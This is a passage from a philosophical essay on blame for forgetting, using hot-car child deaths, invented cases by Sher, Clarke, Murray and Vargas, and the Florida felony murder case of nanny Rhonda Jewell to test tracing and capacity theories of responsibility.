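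Another of Vargas's cases is closer to the mother's because it involves a habit. Ruben comes home excited after his team wins a football game and he has had a few beers. He throws his four-year-old niece lightly into the air, as he always does, but she wriggles and he drops her, breaking her leg. Vargas says that Ruben could not have foreseen how the beer, the win and the wriggling would combine. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that he didn't need to foresee this, because he knew, or should have known, that anyone who throws a child into the air might fail to catch her. They say this should always have been "in the back of his mind".

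That seems right about Ruben, because the danger of dropping a child is obvious from throwing her. Parents don't see the same kind of danger in a drive to day care, and they so rarely leave a child behind that most never have a reason to learn about it from their own driving.

The objection is stronger for a parent who never thought about reminders at all. Fischer and Tognazzini discuss a similar case, Vargas's Paulina, who takes her small son to a park in Florida and freezes when an alligator comes for him. They doubt that she is to blame for freezing, but say that if she is, it is because she was negligent in never having thought about Florida's wildlife before the trip. That earlier failure was also unwitting. If Paulina is to blame for it, then people can be to blame for an unwitting omission without any knowing fault behind it, and it is unclear why we needed to go back to an earlier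 time instead of blaming her for the later omission. If she is not to blame for it, the tracing has to go back further, and the regress that Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy describe begins again.

### Forgetting a birthday and forgetting a child

Fischer and Tognazzini also apply their view to Angela Smith's example of forgetting a friend's birthday. They agree with Smith that she could be at fault without having chosen anything, but they think her fault lies in the precautions she didn't take. She was free to put the date on her calendar or set an email reminder, as good friends do. If she had done both, stuck a note on her bathroom mirror, and still forgotten, her friend would have no good reason to blame her.

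This view is persuasive about birthdays, and it fits Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong's finding that people blame forgetting less when the person had tried to remember. It would give Harris a partial defence if he was telling the truth about his habit of looking back. The defence would not be complete because, unlike a note on the mirror, the precaution he chose was one he also had to remember.

The comparison with a parent fails because everyone knows they forget dates, which is why calendars exist, but far fewer people think they could forget their own child. The more a parent thinks about the child, the stranger the idea seems. So a missing calendar entry can be a sign that a friendship doesn't matter much to someone, but if a parent has no reminder in the car, it may only mean that they can't imagine the danger.

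### The condition Nelkin and Rickless set

In *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, Nelkin and Rickless's version of tracing requires past opportunities to avoid the omission, but not an earlier decision. A person has such an opportunity only if they are generally aware of "the risk of such an omission".

The Internet Encyclopedia places Nelkin and Rickless with those who require actual foresight, which for them means awareness of an increased risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that a person can be to blame for a wrong because she was aware of doing something that posed a risk of forgetting, even if she never decided to run the risk against her own better judgment. It also groups them with philosophers who think awareness can be dormant, so a parent could have it without the thought crossing her mind that morning.

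This means that anyone who wants to blame the Georgia mother does not have to find a moment when she decided to go without a reminder. She had opportunities every day, at home and again outside the day care, to put her bag beside the baby. The remaining question is whether she was aware of the risk of "such an omission", and the answer depends on how broadly we read those words.

If the relevant awareness is of forgetting in general, the mother certainly had it, as every adult does. If it is of forgetting a child in a car, she may have been one of the many who think that impossible. The narrower reading seems better, because awareness matters here for the grounds it gives a person to act. Knowing that you forget things is a reason to write a shopping list, but it is a reason to put your bag on the back seat only if you can imagine forgetting your child there. On this reading, Nelkin and Rickless's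 view would leave many first-time forgetters blameless, though they developed it partly to keep the ordinary judgment that many such people are to blame.

### A parent who had already had a warning

Tracing works much better for some parents. Imagine that Ellen drives to her office with her son asleep in the back, forgets him and gets as far as the lift, where a colleague's baby photos remind her. She runs back and finds him still asleep after three minutes. That evening she thinks she ought to start putting her bag next to him, but she doesn't. A month later she forgets him again and he dies.

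At the car door on the second morning, Ellen is no different from the Georgia mother. She hasn't chosen to leave him, isn't aware that he is there, and loves him just as much. But a month earlier she learned that she, in particular, could forget this child in this car. She knew of a free precaution and had 30 days to take it. Her case meets both conditions of tracing, on both the foresight and foreseeability versions, and her opportunity and awareness also meet Nelkin and Rickless's requirements.

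Whether she can be blamed depends on why she did nothing. If she thought each morning that she should move the bag and couldn't be bothered, she knowingly did wrong, and even Zimmerman and Levy could blame her. If she decided that the scare proved she would always remember in time, she no longer foresaw the danger, but a reasonable person would have, so she is clearly to blame only on the foreseeability version. The case is hardest if she fully intended to start using the bag but forgot, because her failure to take the precaution would then be another unwitting omission. A tracing theorist can fairly reply that she was thinking clearly about the danger that evening and could have put the bag in the car at once, though that fault is smaller than one she repeated for a month.

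Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* answers two philosophers who would accept that Ellen is at fault but deny that tracing explains why. Matt King argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains the blame in such cases, so Ellen would be to blame simply for being reckless after a warning. Andrew Khoury argues that people can't be responsible for the consequences of their actions at all. If Khoury is right, Ellen is to blame for ignoring the scare but not for her son's death, and she is just as blameworthy as a neighbour who ignored the same kind of scare and was lucky.

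Khoury's view has some appeal here because the earlier faults, such as not moving a bag, are so small, and presumably many parents who have had a fright in the car change nothing. Tracing can explain why Ellen is to blame for a death, but it doesn't show that she is a much worse person than those parents or deserves much more blame.

The Georgia mother's lawyer called her son's death an isolated incident. If a trial produced evidence that she had once before started to drive off without the baby, her case would be like Ellen's. Without similar evidence, tracing supports at most some blame for staying on the phone when she still had a child to fetch, and only if the prosecutor's account is right and the call could have waited.

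### When the car does the reminding

The strongest evidence that reminders matter comes from a change in where children sit. In the 1990s safety experts advised parents to move child seats to the back, away from the front airbags. Kids and Car Safety counts about two deaths a year among children unknowingly left in cars in the ten years before the change, and 22 a year afterwards. Better reporting probably accounts for some of the rise, but parents did not become ten times as careless. Seeing the baby in the front seat had reminded parents without their having to set anything up, and they lost that reminder by following good advice.

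Carmakers have tried to restore a reminder, most commonly with a system that tracks the rear doors. If the driver opened a rear door before setting off, the car chimes and shows a message at the end of the trip. The system doesn't detect a child, and it can miss one if no rear door opened before the drive. It also chimes when the back seat is empty, which may be a more serious failing. Two children had got out at the day care, so a rear door of the Georgia mother's car probably opened just before the last part of her drive, and a system like this would have chimed at the hospital. It would also have chimed there on all her other working days, when the back seat was empty. Kids and Car Safety knows of at least seven children who died in vehicles that had such an alert.

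Some Toyota, Volvo, Kia and Hyundai models have sensors that detect an occupant, and three child-seat makers sell seats with alerts. An alert that sounds only when a child is there is much harder to dismiss. Ford wants Congress to require radar that would sound the horn and lower the windows.

Congress has already passed a less ambitious measure. Section 24222 of the 2021 infrastructure law told NHTSA to require new cars to remind drivers to check the back seat. WSB-TV correctly reports that the law requires only this reminder, although Kids and Car Safety describes the provision as aimed at technology that detects a child. NHTSA missed its November 2023 deadline and still had not written the rule in August 2026. Carmakers therefore did not have to install anything, although most fit the simple reminder under a voluntary pledge.

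Italy put the duty on drivers instead. Under a 2018 law, anyone driving a child under four must use a device that sounds an alarm if the child is left behind, and police have been able to fine drivers without one since March 2020. Because the law applies to everyone driving a small child, parents will find it hard to dismiss the warning as meant for somebody else. An Italian parent who knowingly drives without the device omits a precaution that the law requires against exactly this danger. If that parent then forgets the child, the blame can be traced to that earlier choice, much as it can for Ellen. A parent whose device failed without warning would be in the same position as the friend with the note on her mirror, and tracing would give no reason to blame them.

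## George Sher's forgotten dog: blame for an unused capacity

Some devoted parents take every sensible precaution and still forget. Neither tracing nor quality of will gives a reason to blame them. Anyone who does blame them has to blame them for the forgetting itself. Capacity theorists do this because they think the parent could and should have remembered. Many capacity theorists discuss a case that the philosopher George Sher invented for his book *Who Knew?* (2009).

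Alessandra goes to pick up her children from school on a hot day and leaves the family dog, Sheba, in the car. She has done this many times, and the pick-up has always been quick. This time she spends several hours sorting out a case of misbehaviour, badly judged punishment and administrative bungling. She forgets Sheba, who is unconscious from the heat when Alessandra gets back to the car. Sher thinks that we blame Alessandra, even though she did not realise anything was wrong.

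### What an invented case can settle

Because Alessandra is hypothetical, Sher can stipulate that she forgot her dog, Sheba, whereas the jurors at Justin Ross Harris's trial had to decide whether he forgot his son. Sher can also stipulate that she loves the dog, whereas most of the evidence that Miles Harrison loved his son came from friends and relatives. She was distracted because she was looking after her children, which is to her credit. Sheba is badly hurt, but no child has died, so we are less likely to blame Alessandra out of horror at the outcome, as Levy suspects we do in hot-car cases.

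But Alessandra did choose to leave a dog in a hot car, and some people would call that careless however short the errand. A tracing theorist can blame her for that choice, as a critic might blame the Georgia mother for leaving her baby in the car while she took the older children in. Clarke's *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission* rewrites the case to remove this complication. Bob arrives at his daughter's school at 2:45pm and parks where parking is banned from 3pm because the buses need the space. Picking her up never takes more than a couple of minutes. That day an administrator mistakenly insists that she has misbehaved badly, the argument lasts half an hour, and Bob's car blocks the buses. He was allowed to park there at 2:45, and setting a timer every day for a two-minute errand would be excessive. Clarke still thinks Bob is to blame for the delay. Few people would disagree, but delaying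 some buses is too minor to help much in deciding whether a parent should feel guilty for a death.

Not everyone shares Sher's judgment. In *'But What Does that Say About Me?'*, Greenberg argues that blame is out of place in Alessandra's case, and that punishment would definitely be out of place if she had forgotten a child and the child had died. He thinks a conscientious and reasonable person might make such a slip, and that "we all have our off days". An invented case can remove doubts about what happened, but people may still disagree about whether the person is to blame.

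### Sher's conditions

Sher argues against what he calls the searchlight view, which compares awareness to a beam of light. On this view, people are responsible only for the features and results of their acts that they are aware of. This is close to the awareness part of the puzzle's second claim. In a 2010 review of the book for the online law journal Jotwell, the criminal law theorist Kimberly Ferzan explains that Sher thinks the searchlight view is tempting because it suits someone who is deciding what to do. While Alessandra is arguing with the school, she can't take account of a dog she isn't thinking about. But when we ask who is responsible for something, we look back on it from the outside, and Alessandra can do that too.

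Sher also answers the objection that it is unfair to blame people for what they weren't aware of and so couldn't control. He points out that norms regularly guide people without their noticing. We follow rules of logic without thinking about them, and an honest person often doesn't consider lying. But in these cases the norm did guide the person. It is harder to show that blame is fair when nothing prompted the person to do the right thing.

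Sher sets two conditions for responsibility without awareness:

1. The person should have been aware of what they were doing wrong.
2. Their lack of awareness came from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make them who they are.

Sher needs the second condition because "you should have known" is not enough to connect the failure to the person. In *Responsibility and Vigilance*, Murray explains the problem with Clarke's example of a husband who forgets to buy milk. If his partner tells him he should have known, she accounts for one failure, not buying the milk, by pointing to another, not paying attention. She has not yet mentioned anything about him that explains either.

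Sher also limits the first condition to what a person could have known, so we can't fault a blind person for not seeing something. But traits that fall short of an incapacity, such as absent-mindedness, don't lower the standard.

Both conditions seem to fit Lyn Balfour. She should have been aware that Bryce was in the car, and her late night and long phone call both came from a habit of taking on too much, which her lawyer called her tragic flaw. On Sher's view, her forgetting is her own because it came from the sort of person she is, even though the trait behind it was generosity.

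Ferzan objects that this makes the responsible self very broad, because Sher identifies people with their conscious minds, their reason and whatever causes these. She asks whether we are then blaming Alessandra for her action, her character or her whole make-up. The problem is clearest when the cause is something everyone shares. If Diamond is right, Balfour drove past the sitter's neighbourhood partly because her basal ganglia were guiding her along a familiar route. Her basal ganglia are as much a part of her as her generosity, but a lapse they cause does not seem to discredit her.

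Sher can reply that forgetting a child breaks a standard, while a hiccup does not. But then his second condition does little more than identify whose failure it was. Later capacity theorists have tried to say more exactly which failures belong to a person in a way that matters for blame.

### Raz: what we can count on ourselves to do

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, offers one answer. His mentor, H. L. A. Hart, had based responsibility for negligence on people's capacities. In *From Normativity to Responsibility* (2011), Raz argues that we are responsible for conduct that results from our powers of rational agency, our ability to respond to reasons, whether these powers work properly or misfire. He makes an exception when something such as sleep, drugs or amnesia has blocked them. The conduct must also fall within what he calls our domain of secure competence, the range of things we can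 do without first having to ask whether we will succeed.

Greenberg explains that Raz has in mind people like a driver who forgets to check his brakes and hits the car in front. If the driver had early dementia and could remember such things only with enormous effort, checking the brakes would fall outside his domain, and he would not be responsible.

Raz's view is narrower than Sher's because the lapse must be a malfunction of the person's ability to act for reasons, not just an effect of something in their make-up. Raz also explains why we should accept such malfunctions as our own. Our sense of who we are depends on being able to rely on these abilities, so to disown their failures is, in a phrase Clarke quotes, "to be false to who we are". Harrison could have sincerely said that his memory had failed and that this had nothing to do with him only if he saw himself as a man nobody could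 trust to remember his own son.

Many parents are certain that they could never forget a child, which makes it hard to trace their blame to their failure to set a reminder. On Raz's view, that certainty counts against them because it shows that they regard remembering the child as something they can do without fail.

Murray and Vargas think Raz relies too much on what people believe about their abilities, since people often overrate themselves, and that their actual reliability matters more. For parents the two standards usually give the same result, because parents very rarely leave a child behind. But some drives are harder than others. Greenberg discusses a question about this from the legal philosopher Ori Herstein, using a rugby kicker who makes 90% of her kicks but usually misses certain very difficult ones. Herstein would leave those kicks out of her secure competence. Watson's father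 had a harder task than a parent on a routine drop-off, but it can't have been one that most parents would fail.

Raz's account leaves a gap because he distinguishes responsibility from blame. He says people are to blame for conduct they are responsible for unless they have an excuse. Greenberg objects that a theory of blame must then include an account of what counts as an excuse.

### Clarke: a fault of the will without bad will

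Clarke answers that question with the example of the forgotten milk. His wife phones as he is leaving the office, and he promises to buy milk at a shop on his way home. He starts thinking about a paper he is writing and arrives home without it. Relying on his memory was reasonable, and setting an alarm for such a short trip would have been close to compulsive, so he did nothing wrong earlier. Clarke still thinks his wife would be right to blame him, though he hopes she would give him a break.

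He proposes that a responsible adult is to blame for an unwitting omission if two things are true:

- They were free to do the thing they omitted, with the ability and the opportunity to do it.
- Their failure to realise what they were omitting fell below a cognitive standard that applies to them, given their abilities and their situation.

The standard is lower for someone with a poor memory, or for someone who has just driven past a horrifying crash. It isn't an obligation to remember, because remembering isn't an action, and it isn't an ideal, because ideally nobody would forget anything.

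Clarke thinks stress and fatigue can mask a capacity and at least partly excuse the resulting failure, so he can blame some forgetful parents less than others. Nothing unusual was taxing the memory of Watson's father, but Balfour was badly short of sleep, and so, by her lawyer's account, was the Georgia mother. Clarke's view fits Murray and colleagues' finding that people blamed Randy less for forgetting the cake ingredients when he had just received upsetting news.

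Clarke, unlike tracing theorists, thinks people can be to blame for forgetting even when they took adequate precautions. He imagines noticing that his car has a low tyre and leaving himself a note on the dresser. In the morning he overlooks the note, gets a flat and misses a meeting, and his colleagues have to rearrange their schedules. He doesn't think he should have done more, such as taping a reminder to the steering wheel, but he thinks he is still slightly to blame. Fischer and Tognazzini would not blame a friend who had set several reminders and still forgot a birthday. On Clarke's view, a parent whose child-seat alarm failed could still be to blame for forgetting.

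This account still has to explain why the blame is moral, rather than the kind of criticism we make of a careless typist. In *Accounting for Failure*, Clarke says that the person's failure must be a failure of rationality. The father in the hot-car case has a standing plan to take his baby to the child-care centre. When he reaches the turning, that plan should become an intention to turn now. It doesn't, and he does something he very much prefers not to do. Clarke calls this a fault of the will, although nothing is wrong with what the father wants, values or cares about.

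Someone who drops a vase hasn't failed in this way, so Clarke does not morally blame them, and he says the same of Blair Walsh, an American football player who missed a field goal. He could give the same answer to the case in which Harrison stumbles while carrying Chase downstairs, because a stumble is a failure of the body and not, like forgetting to turn, a failure to carry out a decision.

### Murray and Vargas: vigilance

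In *Vigilance and Control*, Murray and Vargas give a more specific account of the ability that forgetful people fail to use. They call it vigilance, the capacity to bring to mind the considerations relevant to what one should do, and explain it with two cases.

In the first, Bourbon, Randy is about to leave for the office when Al phones to say they are out of bourbon. Randy promises to pick some up at a liquor store on his usual route. He starts thinking about a paper and arrives at work without the bourbon. Al will blame him, and Murray and Vargas think Al is right to do so.

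In the second case, Lottery, Faye is unemployed and needs money for her family. She walks past a store that is about to give a large cash prize to its millionth customer. If she had gone in, she would have won, but she had no way to tell that from the street, and nobody would blame her for walking on.

Randy and Faye could both easily have gone into a shop, and neither was aware of any reason to do so. But Randy had forgotten the relevant information, whereas Faye never had it. Clarke tests this difference by altering the Zimmerman example on which Lottery is based. In his version, Sam has read in the morning paper that a dummy in the store window will raise its hand when the next customer is due to win. He walks past the raised hand because he has forgotten the article. Clarke thinks that Sam's wife might now have a complaint, though Sam is no more aware of the prize than Faye is. A parent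 who forgets a child is like Randy and Clarke's Sam, because the parent had the relevant information, having strapped the child in or seen someone else do it.

Murray and Vargas use psychology to argue that ordinary adults have this capacity. When a habit conflicts with a plan, the brain's cognitive control system detects the conflict and can favour the plan. Randy would have bought the bourbon if this had happened as he passed the store, and Balfour would likewise have turned off for the sitter's.

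People are at fault when they have this capacity but exercise it less than others can reasonably demand. Murray and Vargas trace the demand to commitments, such as friendship or a promise. A demand is unreasonable if the person has good grounds for refusing the role. For example, someone hopeless with maps can refuse to guide a group through a foreign city. It is also unreasonable if circumstances undermine the person's competence, such as when someone is holding a gun to their head. Murray adds that the demand varies with the situation. A driver needs little vigilance on a dry, straight, empty highway but a great deal on a crowded city street at night.

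A parent can't easily refuse the role once a small child is in the car, and few of these mornings involve anything like a gun, though serious exhaustion might count as defeating a parent's competence. So the demand on parents is high, and it should be highest when the routine has changed. Heavy traffic shows a driver that extra care is needed. A sleeping baby gives no such sign, but a change of plan does. Murray and Vargas also count writing notes and setting reminders as ways of retaining information, so they can criticise a parent for relying on memory alone without showing that the parent foresaw forgetting the child.

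They also suggest why parents such as Harrison blame themselves. People want to be reliable in the roles they value, and by accepting blame for a lapse they show themselves and others that they still claim to be competent. One bad pass doesn't make anyone doubt that LeBron James can play basketball, but a single lapse, if grave enough, can threaten anyone's claim to be reliable. This is a plausible account of why parents accept blame, but it does not show that they deserve it, since someone might accept undeserved blame for the same reason.

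### Glitches

In *The Problem of Pure Negligence*, Rosen excuses many lapses as glitches, which are breakdowns in processes the person doesn't control. Clarke argues that this reasoning would also excuse mistakes we blame people for.

His example comes from Ayars (2021), in *Blaming for Unreasonableness*. Marie, an experienced engineer, must decide whether to close a bridge during a stress test. The evidence of danger is extremely clear, and she is fully capable of seeing this, but she keeps the bridge open. It collapses and kills a pedestrian. Marie cares about safety and followed the correct procedure, but Ayars thinks she is to blame. Ayars suggests that the weather might explain her mistake, because people tend to underestimate the chance of disaster on a sunny day, when disasters come to mind less easily. If the father's lapse was a glitch, Marie's was too. Rosen could agree and excuse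 them both, but the pedestrian's family would have good reason to find that hard to accept.

Even so, capacity theorists need to say which breakdowns excuse a person. If a small stroke had wiped out the father's plan, nobody would blame him. Raz would presumably say that a stroke blocks a person's powers and that ordinary forgetting is a malfunction, but he doesn't explain exactly how the two differ. Asking what would correct the mistake, as Amaya does, helps distinguish them. A reminder would not restore a plan that a stroke had destroyed, but it would restore an ordinary forgotten plan at once. The sitter's question did this for Balfour, so she still had the ability to remember.

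This shows that the lapse was the parent's own, but Greenberg asks why it should reflect badly on the parent. He answers with a hybrid theory, on which people are to blame for an unwitting failure only if their capacities misfired within their secure competence and the misfire also showed ill will or too little concern. Alessandra and Harrison meet the first condition but not the second, so they are responsible but not to blame. Greenberg thus reaches the same verdict as Talbert about parents who cared.

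Greenberg describes the philosopher Marcia Baron's reply to an earlier objection of this kind. Baron argues that when someone does wrong, we normally consider them blameworthy unless they have an excuse, and we don't have to find anything else bad about them. If she is right, the capacity theorist has to show only that "I forgot" is no excuse. Otherwise, the theorist has to find something bad in a person whose concerns were all as they should be, and Clarke's fault of the will is the most serious attempt to do so.

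### Could the parent have remembered that morning?

A person with a good memory may still be unable to remember a particular thing at a particular moment. Clarke quotes Larry Alexander and Ferzan's challenge: "try thinking of what you are not thinking of, but should be!" Clarke answers that you can try, by asking yourself whether there is something you should be thinking of.

He also distinguishes two claims about the milk. Perhaps he could not have bought it while remaining unaware of his plan, but even when he was unaware of it, he could have bought the milk, because he could have recalled the plan. The logic is sound. A hiker with a phone in her rucksack can call for help, although she can't call while the phone stays there. But she can decide to take out the phone, and nobody can simply decide to recall a forgotten plan. They can only do something that might bring it back, such as asking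 themselves what they have forgotten, and Clarke himself says it would be obsessive to ask this every day on the way home.

Murray and Vargas reply that "can" has more than one use. When engineers ask whether a dam can hold back a flood, they want a prediction. But an editor who says that an author could have met a deadline may have been almost certain that the author would miss it. The editor is holding the author to a standard that people with similar abilities can reasonably be asked to meet, and we can hold parents to a standard in the same way.

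That reply is convincing only if there is evidence that the person had the ability, and the best evidence is how they have done in similar conditions. The Georgia mother normally went back to the car for her son after taking the other two inside, so she had often done what she failed to do on 29 July, though perhaps not when she was so tired. Watson's father had no such record, because he had never had to drop off his baby on the way to campus. Most parents would have remembered in his place, which is good evidence that most parents have the ability but weaker evidence that he did.

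The ability to do better isn't enough for blame either. A kicker who succeeds nine times out of ten could have made the easy kick she missed, but we don't think she should feel guilty about missing it. Capacity theorists therefore also have to say which abilities matter morally.

### Is memory part of reason?

Ayars thinks only rational capacities matter, meaning the abilities to recognise and respond to reasons for beliefs and desires. Marie drew the wrong conclusion from clear evidence, so her reasoning was at fault. Ayars finds it less obvious that forgetful people are to blame, and thinks philosophers who deny that blame requires ill will are mistaken to rely on parents who forget a child in a hot car.

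Clarke agrees that memory is not a rational capacity, but he argues that turning a plan into action at the right moment is part of being rational. Someone who made excellent plans and never carried them out would be failing at something reason requires. But people can fail to carry out a plan because they ignore it or because it never comes to mind, and only the first is clearly a failure to respond to a reason. A father who thinks of the child-care centre and drives on is irrational in the ordinary sense, but "irrational" seems a strange word for a father who doesn't think of it.

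Ayars's distinction isn't entirely clear either. On a sunny day, Marie misjudges the risk because disasters don't come to mind, just as the child didn't come to the father's mind. If we blame her for an error that begins this way, we need a good reason to excuse him. Marie did go on to make a judgment, and he made none. That is a real difference, but it seems too small to justify blaming only her.

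On Ayars's view, how parents reason after they have forgotten matters more. The missed call that Balfour noticed at about 3pm was only weak evidence that something was wrong. But if the sitter had left a message asking why Bryce had not arrived, and Balfour had heard it and assumed it was a mistake, Ayars could blame her for drawing an unreasonable conclusion from clear evidence, as Marie did.

### Luck

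Whether a plan comes to mind is partly luck, because it depends on processes people aren't aware of. Murray and Vargas admit this but reply that almost any theory that bases responsibility on control has the same problem, and that we can't have the benefits of self-control unless we tolerate some luck.

Whether a lapse does any harm is also largely luck. Perhaps only one in tens of thousands of the lapses that begin in a car ends in a death. Sarah Swan's 2026 review in Jotwell describes how Verónica Rodríguez-Blanco, a legal philosopher, deals with this in a recent book on negligence. Rodríguez-Blanco borrows two drivers, Fate and Fortune, from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Each glances at a sale sign in a shop window, but only Fate hits someone. Rodríguez-Blanco thinks that they are equally careless. Fortune's near miss is a chance to learn, and being held legally liable teaches Fate the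 same lesson more forcefully.

A capacity theorist can similarly say that Harrison and a luckier father who remembers in time are equally to blame for the lapse, though only Harrison has a death to answer for. We have to say much the same about drunk drivers. But driving drunk is a serious fault even when everyone gets home safely, whereas forgetting something for a few minutes is usually a minor one. If Harrison's fault was no worse than Randy's in forgetting the bourbon, then nearly everything people hold against Harrison is bad luck.

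On Murray's view, the demand for vigilance varies with the situation. Parents should be more vigilant about a baby than about bourbon because much more is at stake, so forgetting the baby is a worse failure even if the baby comes to no harm. This implies that Diamond was also at fault, at least a little, when he forgot his sleeping granddaughter. Capacity theorists should accept this. It isn't absurd, because people who remember a child just in time often feel something much like guilt.

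### Responsible but not to blame

Tannenbaum agrees with capacity theorists that such failures are the person's own, but she doesn't think the person is to blame. In *Mere moral failure* (2015), she imagines a woman who promises to help pick up a friend from the airport and takes the freeway, forgetting that it is under construction. The friend waits a long time and then pays for an expensive taxi. Tannenbaum thinks the woman had an obligation to help and failed to fulfil it, but did not violate it. Most people would say either that she violated it or that she met her only real obligation, which was to try.

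Tannenbaum, in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, makes the same argument about people who harm others. According to Clarke, she doesn't count a lapse as a mere moral failure if it comes from a blameworthy trait, such as unreasonable overconfidence. Ellen, who decided after a scare that she would always remember her son in time, might therefore be to blame. Parents who have never had a scare are also overconfident if they think they could not possibly forget. But forgetting is extremely unlikely, so their confidence seems reasonable enough for a lapse to count as a mere moral failure.

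Clarke rejects Tannenbaum's view because he thinks an act can be wrong even if no earlier fault in the person explains it. He also rejects a different compromise by Elinor Mason, who thinks some people who do wrong inadvertently become blameworthy only if they take responsibility afterwards. Clarke replies that they are to blame either way. Mason mostly has close relationships in mind, where it is often good to take responsibility for an accident. But her idea seems to get blame backwards in hot-car deaths. Harrison would be to blame because he took responsibility, while a parent who shrugged off a similar death could escape blame by refusing to.

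Tannenbaum's view doesn't have this result, because on her account a parent has failed the child whether or not the parent admits it. It also gives Harrison more to answer for than Williams's truck driver, because Harrison had an obligation to keep Chase safe and did not fulfil it. But if Tannenbaum is right, Harrison had done no wrong that he needed to forgive himself for.

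## Rhonda Jewell's conviction: when the law punishes forgetting

Gary Watson thinks there is something to forgive when a father forgets his baby in a hot car, but he opposes criminal punishment. In December 2024 a Florida judge sentenced a nanny, Rhonda Jewell, to 17 years in prison for the same kind of lapse. The jury had acquitted her of every charge that required reckless disregard for the baby's life, but convicted her under a law that, as the judge read it, made her state of mind irrelevant.

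### Four children and an early start

In the summer of 2023 Jewell was looking after Stacy Paschal's three children at Paschal's house in Baker County, in northern Florida. On some days she also brought Ariya Paige, the 10-month-old granddaughter of her best friend. Dolan and Monta (2025), in *Opening Brief of Appellant Rhonda Jewell*, reconstruct the events of 19 July from the trial record. They were Jewell's lawyers, but they say the two sides largely agreed about the facts.

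Paschal had a meeting that morning and asked Jewell to come early. Jewell collected Ariya at about 8am. Ariya's mother, Brooke, put her in the back of Jewell's car in a rear-facing seat, with the diaper bag on the floor. Jewell considered stopping at a Burger King but drove on when she saw the line. At about 8:15 she picked up her lunch, water bottle and phone and hurried into the house. Paschal didn't know that Ariya was coming that day, so she didn't ask about her.

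Paschal's three-year-old twins woke within minutes. They wanted back rubs, then breakfast, then help with a puzzle, according to HuffPost's *A Baby Died In A Tragic Accident*. At about 1:15pm Brooke phoned to say she was outside. Jewell remembered the baby only when she opened the door and saw the money in Brooke's hand. She ran to the car, where the temperature had reached 133°F (56°C). Ariya had probably been dead for hours.

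Several of Diamond's risk factors were present. The baby was asleep, the bag was out of sight, and Jewell's schedule had been changing from week to week. Unlike Balfour, who drove past a turning out of habit, Jewell reached the right house but didn't take Ariya out of the car. She also doesn't seem to have believed that Ariya was safe with someone else. She told the police that she didn't have Ariya every day and forgot she was there.

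### Murder without a guilty mind

Prosecutors first charged Jewell with aggravated manslaughter of a child. That charge required culpable negligence, which the jury instructions defined as consciously acting in a way likely to cause death or serious harm. More than a year later, days before the trial, they added charges of third-degree felony murder and of leaving a child under six unattended in a vehicle for more than 15 minutes, which is a felony in Florida if the child suffers great bodily harm.

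Felony murder laws treat a death that happens during a felony as murder, even if nobody meant to kill. The usual justification is that someone who chooses to commit a robbery is responsible for everything that follows. In Jewell's case the felony was leaving Ariya in the car, which she had not chosen to do.

To convict her of that felony, the jurors had to find that she was responsible for Ariya, that Ariya was under six, that Jewell left her for more than 15 minutes, and that Ariya suffered great bodily harm. Nobody disputed this. Jewell's lawyers asked the judge to add that she must have left the baby knowingly, but he refused. The six jurors acquitted her of aggravated manslaughter and five lesser offences and convicted her of the two added charges. The verdict follows from the instructions, although HuffPost called it "seemingly contradictory". The jurors acquitted Jewell of the charges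 that required them to consider her state of mind.

Amber Rollins, who directs Kids and Car Safety, knows of fewer than ten people who have faced a felony murder charge after accidentally leaving a child in a car. In several of those cases, prosecutors alleged intent or blamed drugs or alcohol, but neither applied to Jewell. The prosecutor in her case, Brian Kramer, declined to tell HuffPost why he brought the charge.

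### The State's argument

The State defended the convictions on appeal. *Reply Brief of Appellant Rhonda Jewell* (Dolan and Monta, 2025) quotes and attacks the State's arguments, but they are more serious than the lawyers' scorn suggests.

The State pointed out that neither the statute nor the legislative staff's analysis of it showed any intention to require a guilty mind. The statute's purpose was to protect children from a significant risk, and the judge had followed the standard jury instruction. The defence answered that the statute's silence meant a guilty mind was required, because courts have long presumed that a crime requires one unless the legislature clearly removes the requirement.

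The State also denied that the law punished people who had done nothing deliberate, because a driver takes charge of the child on purpose and sets off knowing the child is there. It argued that a driver who then loses awareness of the child has failed in a duty and could have taken any of several precautions. This argument is close to the capacity view, with some tracing added. Jewell knew the child was in the car, had accepted responsibility for the child and could have put her lunch on the back seat as a reminder.

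Jewell's lawyers replied that taking charge of a child and driving with one are innocent, everyday acts for parents. They cited a Pennsylvania case in which someone carried a pill into prison in a sock, having forgotten it was there. The court held that the person's earlier knowledge of the pill did not mean they had knowingly brought it in. Jewell's lawyers added that the judge in her trial never asked the jury whether she had breached a duty. This is a strong reply, because a jury should have to find a breach if that is what justifies the punishment. Jewell's jurors had heard expert evidence on memory failure and might well have found none.

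The State's best comparisons came from other crimes. Florida can convict an adult of sex with a 16-year-old without proving that the adult knew the child's age. The defence answered that such an adult knows he is having sex and is ignorant only of the child's age. Jewell did not know she was doing the prohibited act.

### The appeal and its limits

In early October 2026, news outlets reported that Florida's First District Court of Appeal had overturned both convictions. Hennen (2026) describes the ruling in *Important Judicial Decision in Florida Overturns Felony Murder Conviction*, written for a group that campaigns to abolish felony murder. By her account, the court held that felony murder cannot rest on a felony that requires no knowledge or intent, and that jurors should have been told they could convict Jewell only if she had knowingly left Ariya in the car.

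The court ordered a new trial, according to Action News Jax's *Sitter responsible for baby's hot-car death in 2023* (2026). Prosecutors would probably struggle to win it on these charges, since the defence says the State has never disputed that it lacks evidence that Jewell knew. One of Ariya's grandmothers told the station that the family was disappointed that someone could use "a defense as simple as 'Oh, I forgot.'"

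The worry is reasonable, because a parent who meant to kill would also claim to have forgotten. But a jury can reject that claim, as the jury in the Harris trial did, and the ruling does not make forgetting a defence to every charge. Legislatures can create offences that require less than knowledge but more than an honest mistake, and many have.

### Criminal negligence does not require awareness

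The usual model for such an offence is the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Under the Code, a person is criminally negligent about a harm if three things are true:

1. There is a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the harm.
2. The person should be aware of the risk.
3. Given what the person was doing and the circumstances they knew about, their failure to perceive the risk is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in their situation.

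A person can be negligent without being aware of the risk, unlike a reckless person, who consciously disregards it. The Code makes negligent homicide a felony, so Diamond is wrong that a crime requires full awareness. Criminal negligence is also a legal exception to the puzzle's second claim, that blame needs a choice, awareness or bad will.

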